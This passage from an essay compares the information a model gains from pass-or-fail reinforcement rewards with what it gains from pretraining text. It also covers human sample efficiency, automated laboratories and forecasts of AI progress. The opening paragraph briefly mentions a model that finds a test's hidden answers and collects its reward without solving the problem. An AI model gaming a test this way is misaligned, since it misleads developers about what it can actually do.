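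The stakes are also different. A hunter with a bad bow goes hungry, even with a good explanation of why it should work. Hunger motivates people and gets rid of bad bows. In principle, a training reward can do both without real suffering or danger, but it must depend on how well the solution works. A model that finds the hidden answers to a test gets its reward without solving the problem. People cheat too, but cheating can't feed a village during a famine.

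People have also had far more time, roughly 300,000 years since our species appeared. Models can think faster than people and work in many copies at once, but they can't make a crop grow or a disease develop any faster. If a learner keeps improving, a shortage of time only delays its progress. But R-Zero started to get worse after its third round, and running the same loop for longer would not have helped.

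## How much feedback would be needed, and how long would it take?

If a learner keeps improving, its progress depends on how much it learns from each attempt and how long each attempt takes. Both are easier to estimate for language models than for people, but the estimates for models still differ enormously.

### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail test result, like the result of a game, carries at most one bit. A model that passes 1 percent of the time gets about 0.08 bits per attempt on average. One that passes 0.1 percent of the time gets about 0.01 bits per attempt, so a thousand attempts give it roughly 10 bits, about as many as a verifier supplies by picking one winner from a thousand programs.

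Human text supplies information much faster than feedback does. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares the two in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that knows only how common each token is can still learn about 11 bits from the next one. Late in pretraining, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain.

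A model that learns by reinforcement has to write a whole answer before it gets its one bit of feedback. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical answer length for the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, and a million tokens for tasks that would take a person an hour or two.

| Signal | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Human text, early in pretraining | up to 16 |
| Human text, late in pretraining | about 3 |
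| Pass or fail after 10,000 tokens | at most 0.0001 |
| Pass or fail after 1 million tokens | at most 0.000001 |

These figures allow a rough estimate for the from-scratch claim. At 3 bits each, the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its V4 models carry about $10^{14}$ bits. To get as many bits from pass-or-fail results, even at the ideal rate of one per attempt, a model would have to generate about $10^{18}$ tokens, or 30,000 times as many as DeepSeek's models were trained on. At a success rate of 1 percent, that multiple would rise to about 370,000.

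Ord describes his figures as upper limits. A model may learn less information than a signal contains, and much of the information in text is hardly worth learning, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

### Why a few bits can go a long way

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The results carry at most one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits in total. That is about as much information as the model would get from 107,000 tokens of text late in pretraining, roughly the length of a novel. Training runs of this size can produce large gains in mathematics, which nobody would expect from training on one more novel.

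*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation for why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, which is puzzling given Ord's reasoning. The essay argues that a reward contains few bits, but all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in a page of text concern things that hardly affect the task, such as which of two synonyms the writer chose, and obscure the useful ones.

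As evidence, the essay points out that a model usually improves less when it imitates its own successful answers, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. This evidence is weaker than it seems because imitating successes also discards the failures, which is probably why rejection fine-tuning levelled off in the experiment with the invented grammar.

The explanation still seems broadly right, and the essay accepts that it implies a limit on feedback. A few well-targeted bits of feedback are enough when the pretrained model is already close to what the task requires, but learning a language from scratch takes far too many. Developers therefore often train the pretrained model on text that resembles the task first, so that it succeeds often enough for rewards to be useful.

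Ord draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. He suspects that reinforcement learning can make a model extremely good at the tasks it practises but does little to improve its other skills, whereas pretraining improves thousands of skills at once. DeepMind's early game-playing programs fit this pattern, since training on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

### Error messages, measurements and criticism

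When a program fails, the computer usually reports more than the failure itself. It may report a division by zero on line 73 and print the input that caused it. If a program has 128 lines and 16 possible kinds of error, all equally likely, the line and the kind of error supply up to 11 bits of information.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on these messages. The model writes a program, receives the error message, and then recalculates the probability of each token in the program with the message in its context. If a token now looks like a mistake, its probability falls, and training teaches the model to avoid that token even without the message. On competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8 percent accuracy with this method, compared with 41.2 percent for an improved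 version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

The method needs a model that understands error messages, and the gains were larger for stronger models. A network with random weights would learn nothing from the words "division by zero". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026), the method can also miss delayed effects because it judges each choice without counting how that choice changes later situations. In a simple two-step problem, this kind of training stopped improving at an average reward of 1/3 when 2/5 was possible.

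Measurements can help in a similar way. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes a search for molecules that bind to a target protein. One molecule scores 5.0 overall and another 4.2, but a fuller report shows that the first binds more weakly because it lacks a chemical group the second has. A sensible next step is to add that group to the first molecule. A language model given such reports needed 3.8 times fewer runs of the binding simulator than a reinforcement learning program built for designing molecules.

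Marking each of 20 steps right or wrong supplies up to 20 bits, compared with one for marking only the final answer, but as Stanford AI Lab points out, the learner still has to guess what was wrong with a bad step and how to fix it. Written criticism can explain both. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training taught models to revise an answer after criticism but hardly improved their first attempts. First attempts improved when they trained models to produce the revised answer straight away or to predict the criticism.

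However, criticism written by a person is human data, and much of the content of criticism written by a language model comes from the human text that model was trained on. Error messages and measurements don't have this problem. So far they have cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or four, which is valuable but small compared with a gap of 30,000.

### How much data do people need?

People learn from far less data than language models do, which suggests that much better learning is possible. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set off a debate about sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close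 to a million times as many.

The gap is smaller for basic grammar. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that two small models became fairly competent after the equivalent of about 230 billion words, which is about 2,300 times the roughly 100 million words a child has encountered by age 13.

A common reply is that children also see, hear and touch things. A commenter in the debate cited an estimate that the human senses gather a billion bits a second. Over 18 years of waking life, that is about $4\times10^{17}$ bits, roughly 4,000 times the amount in DeepSeek's training text, so by this count people learn less efficiently than the model.

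Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that the raw count of sensory bits is meaningless, because most of what the senses deliver is repetitive and predictable. Someone who stares at a screen for an hour receives trillions of bits, but nearly all of them repeat the moment before. He adds that the useful content of an image usually comes to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that blind and deaf people often have normal reasoning ability despite receiving far less sensory data. This is a strong argument against counting raw bits, but it doesn't show that experience beyond language is unimportant. A deafblind person still learns a great deal by touch and movement, and nobody has grown up on text alone.

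A second reply is that most comparisons between human and machine learning are unfair. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 hours of supervised practice its author needed before she could get a driving licence with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's self-driving system has covered. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 130,000 times her practice. But *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that a teenager arrives with almost two decades of learning about objects, motion and other people. In an experiment it cites, researchers disguised the familiar objects in a simple video game, and the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20.

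Byrnes replied in the comments that the comparison is still informative, because no existing program could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. Teenagers' prior learning explains some of the gap, but it is unclear how much because nobody has tried either experiment.

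Larger models need less data, but this can't close the gap by itself if current trends hold. The usual formula for a model's prediction error is

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of data, and $E$ is the error that no model can avoid. Suppose the last two terms are equal. A model with unlimited parameters has no middle term, so it can let the data term double without any loss of accuracy. With a typical $\beta$ of 0.28, it then needs $2^{1/0.28}$, or about 12, times less data. Patel gives a figure of about ten and concludes that people are on a different curve altogether. One of the readers who answered Patel objected that people would do very badly at predicting the next token, so the formula doesn't measure what people are good at. That is a fair criticism of the calculation, but it leaves the difference in driving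 practice unexplained.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, avoids part of the problem by training small models on speech to children. He used up to 24 million words, about what a three-year-old has heard, and compared the models with vocabulary records for 1,841 children. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age $t$ as $t^{\kappa}$. If children accumulated evidence at a steady rate, $\kappa$ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. His estimates of $\kappa$ for children range from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. The corresponding exponent for the language models was around 1.

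A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas an older child can pick up "ibex" on a trip to the zoo. Frank suggests that children's learning, memory and processing speed change as they grow, and that they use the words they know to work out new ones. His data come from parents' reports of what children say, so children may seem to learn words faster partly because they are getting better at speaking. He also used small models of an old design. Larger models can learn a new word from a few examples in their context window, but only after training on far more words than a child hears.

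If developers could reproduce this acceleration, all estimates of the required feedback would fall. Until then, the low efficiency mostly makes training expensive. Patel points out that a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses. This works for common tasks, where the company can buy or generate more training examples, but in a new science each additional example may require another experiment.

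### How much effort did human knowledge take?

We can roughly estimate the effort behind human knowledge from the number of people ever born, which demographers put at about 117 billion. Suppose they lived for 25 years on average, since many died in infancy, and were awake for 5,000 hours a year. Together they were awake for about $1.5\times10^{16}$ hours. If they spent 1% of that time trying things and noticing the results, that comes to about $1.5\times10^{14}$ hours.

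The total is far smaller if we count only professional research. The world has about 9 million full-time researchers. If their number had always grown by 4 percent a year, they and their predecessors would have worked about 225 million years in total. At 2,000 hours a year, that is $4.5\times10^{11}$ hours.

A million copies of a model working around the clock at ten times human speed would put in as many hours as the researchers in about five years, but would need about 1,700 years to match the broader estimate. Both figures rest on guesses, and the choice of what to count changes the answer more than 300-fold.

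Machines might need much less effort than people did. They can start from what people have written, and they needn't repeat the many discoveries that people made, lost and made again. Most people also spent their lives growing food or raising children, with little chance to investigate anything systematically. But machines might instead need much more effort, because they may learn less from each trial and the estimate leaves out the evolution that produced human brains. The estimate is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for machines. It also leaves out time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

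### Waiting for experiments

Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, can shorten some of these waits. In July 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described one that makes quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays. The laboratory changes the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The team reported collecting at least ten times as much data as with earlier methods.

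In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger example. GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins without living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, testing more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The best mixture cut the cost of ingredients by about 40 percent, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. The companies demonstrated this for only one protein, and people still had to prepare reagents and supervise the work.

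If each mixture yielded a measurement worth 10 bits, the whole project supplied about 360,000 bits, not much more than the 320,000 from the mathematics problems. A computer can check the answers to those problems in hours, while the laboratory needed robots, chemicals and time for the reactions to run.

More robots allow more tests in each round, but they don't make a round any shorter. A plant breeder who gets two harvests a year needs ten years for 20 rounds of selection, however many fields are available. Faster thinking has a similar limit. If physical experiments take up a fraction $f$ of a project's time, and a machine does everything else $s$ times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

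$$\frac{1}{f+(1-f)/s}.$$

With $f$ at 30 percent and $s$ at 100, the project finishes only 3.3 times faster. Machines could beat this limit by choosing better experiments or replacing some with simulations, but showing that a simulation is accurate enough to trust may itself take experiments.

### Do discoveries get harder to make?

The estimates so far assume that the next discovery will take about as much work as the last. The best-known evidence against this assumption is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measure research productivity by dividing a field's rate of improvement by its number of researchers. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has grown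 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

One objection is that the economists measure improvement in percentages. A steady percentage is a very demanding standard, because each doubling of transistors adds as many as all the earlier doublings combined. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity tends to rise by fairly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If he is right, the decline is less severe but still exists, because 23 times as much research effort produces about the same yearly gain.

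Another objection is that the decline may come from how people organise research. Scientists duplicate one another's work, apply for grants and spend longer in training than they used to, and machines might avoid much of this. But if the decline happens because the easy discoveries come first, machines will face it too, and sooner, because they will use up those discoveries faster.

Suppose research productivity halves with every 13 years' worth of progress at today's pace, and machines raise research effort tenfold and keep it there. Progress would at first be ten times as fast, then slow as discoveries became harder. After about 17 years, it would be back to today's pace, and the field would have made about 43 years' worth of progress. The number of machines would have to keep growing to hold the pace at ten times today's.

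### Two forecasts from 2026

Forecasters have to estimate how much models will improve with each increase in computing power. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds from OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models that 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as letting a finished model do 100 times as much computation per question. In the online version, *How well does RL scale*, he estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much computation for reinforcement learning. Developers could make large increases at first because they started from a very low level, but he says further increases on that scale will soon be impractical. In a 2026 discussion of his work, Ord said he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

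The low number of bits per token explains only part of this. If every bit took 10,000 tokens, all gains would require more computation, but later gains wouldn't require more than earlier ones. Longer answers could have that effect. In an early version of DeepSeek-R1, the average answer grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of attempts $n$, total computation grows as $n^2$, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times the attempts. This slowdown is milder than the one Ord estimates.

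Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. A task too expensive to practise this year may be affordable next year.

A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the opposite forecast to Ord's. He accepts that language models learn inefficiently, but expects them to acquire useful skills anyway through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. He thinks artificial general intelligence will probably arrive as models grow from ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion, and that data centres able to handle the largest of these will be widely available in three to five years. But without a breakthrough in sample efficiency, he expects such systems to learn deep skills slowly and not to lead quickly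 to superintelligence.

Investors have also backed the from-scratch claim. In April 2026, Silver raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence through experience and play, without imitating human data. Transformer reports that the company has no product and probably won't for quite some time.
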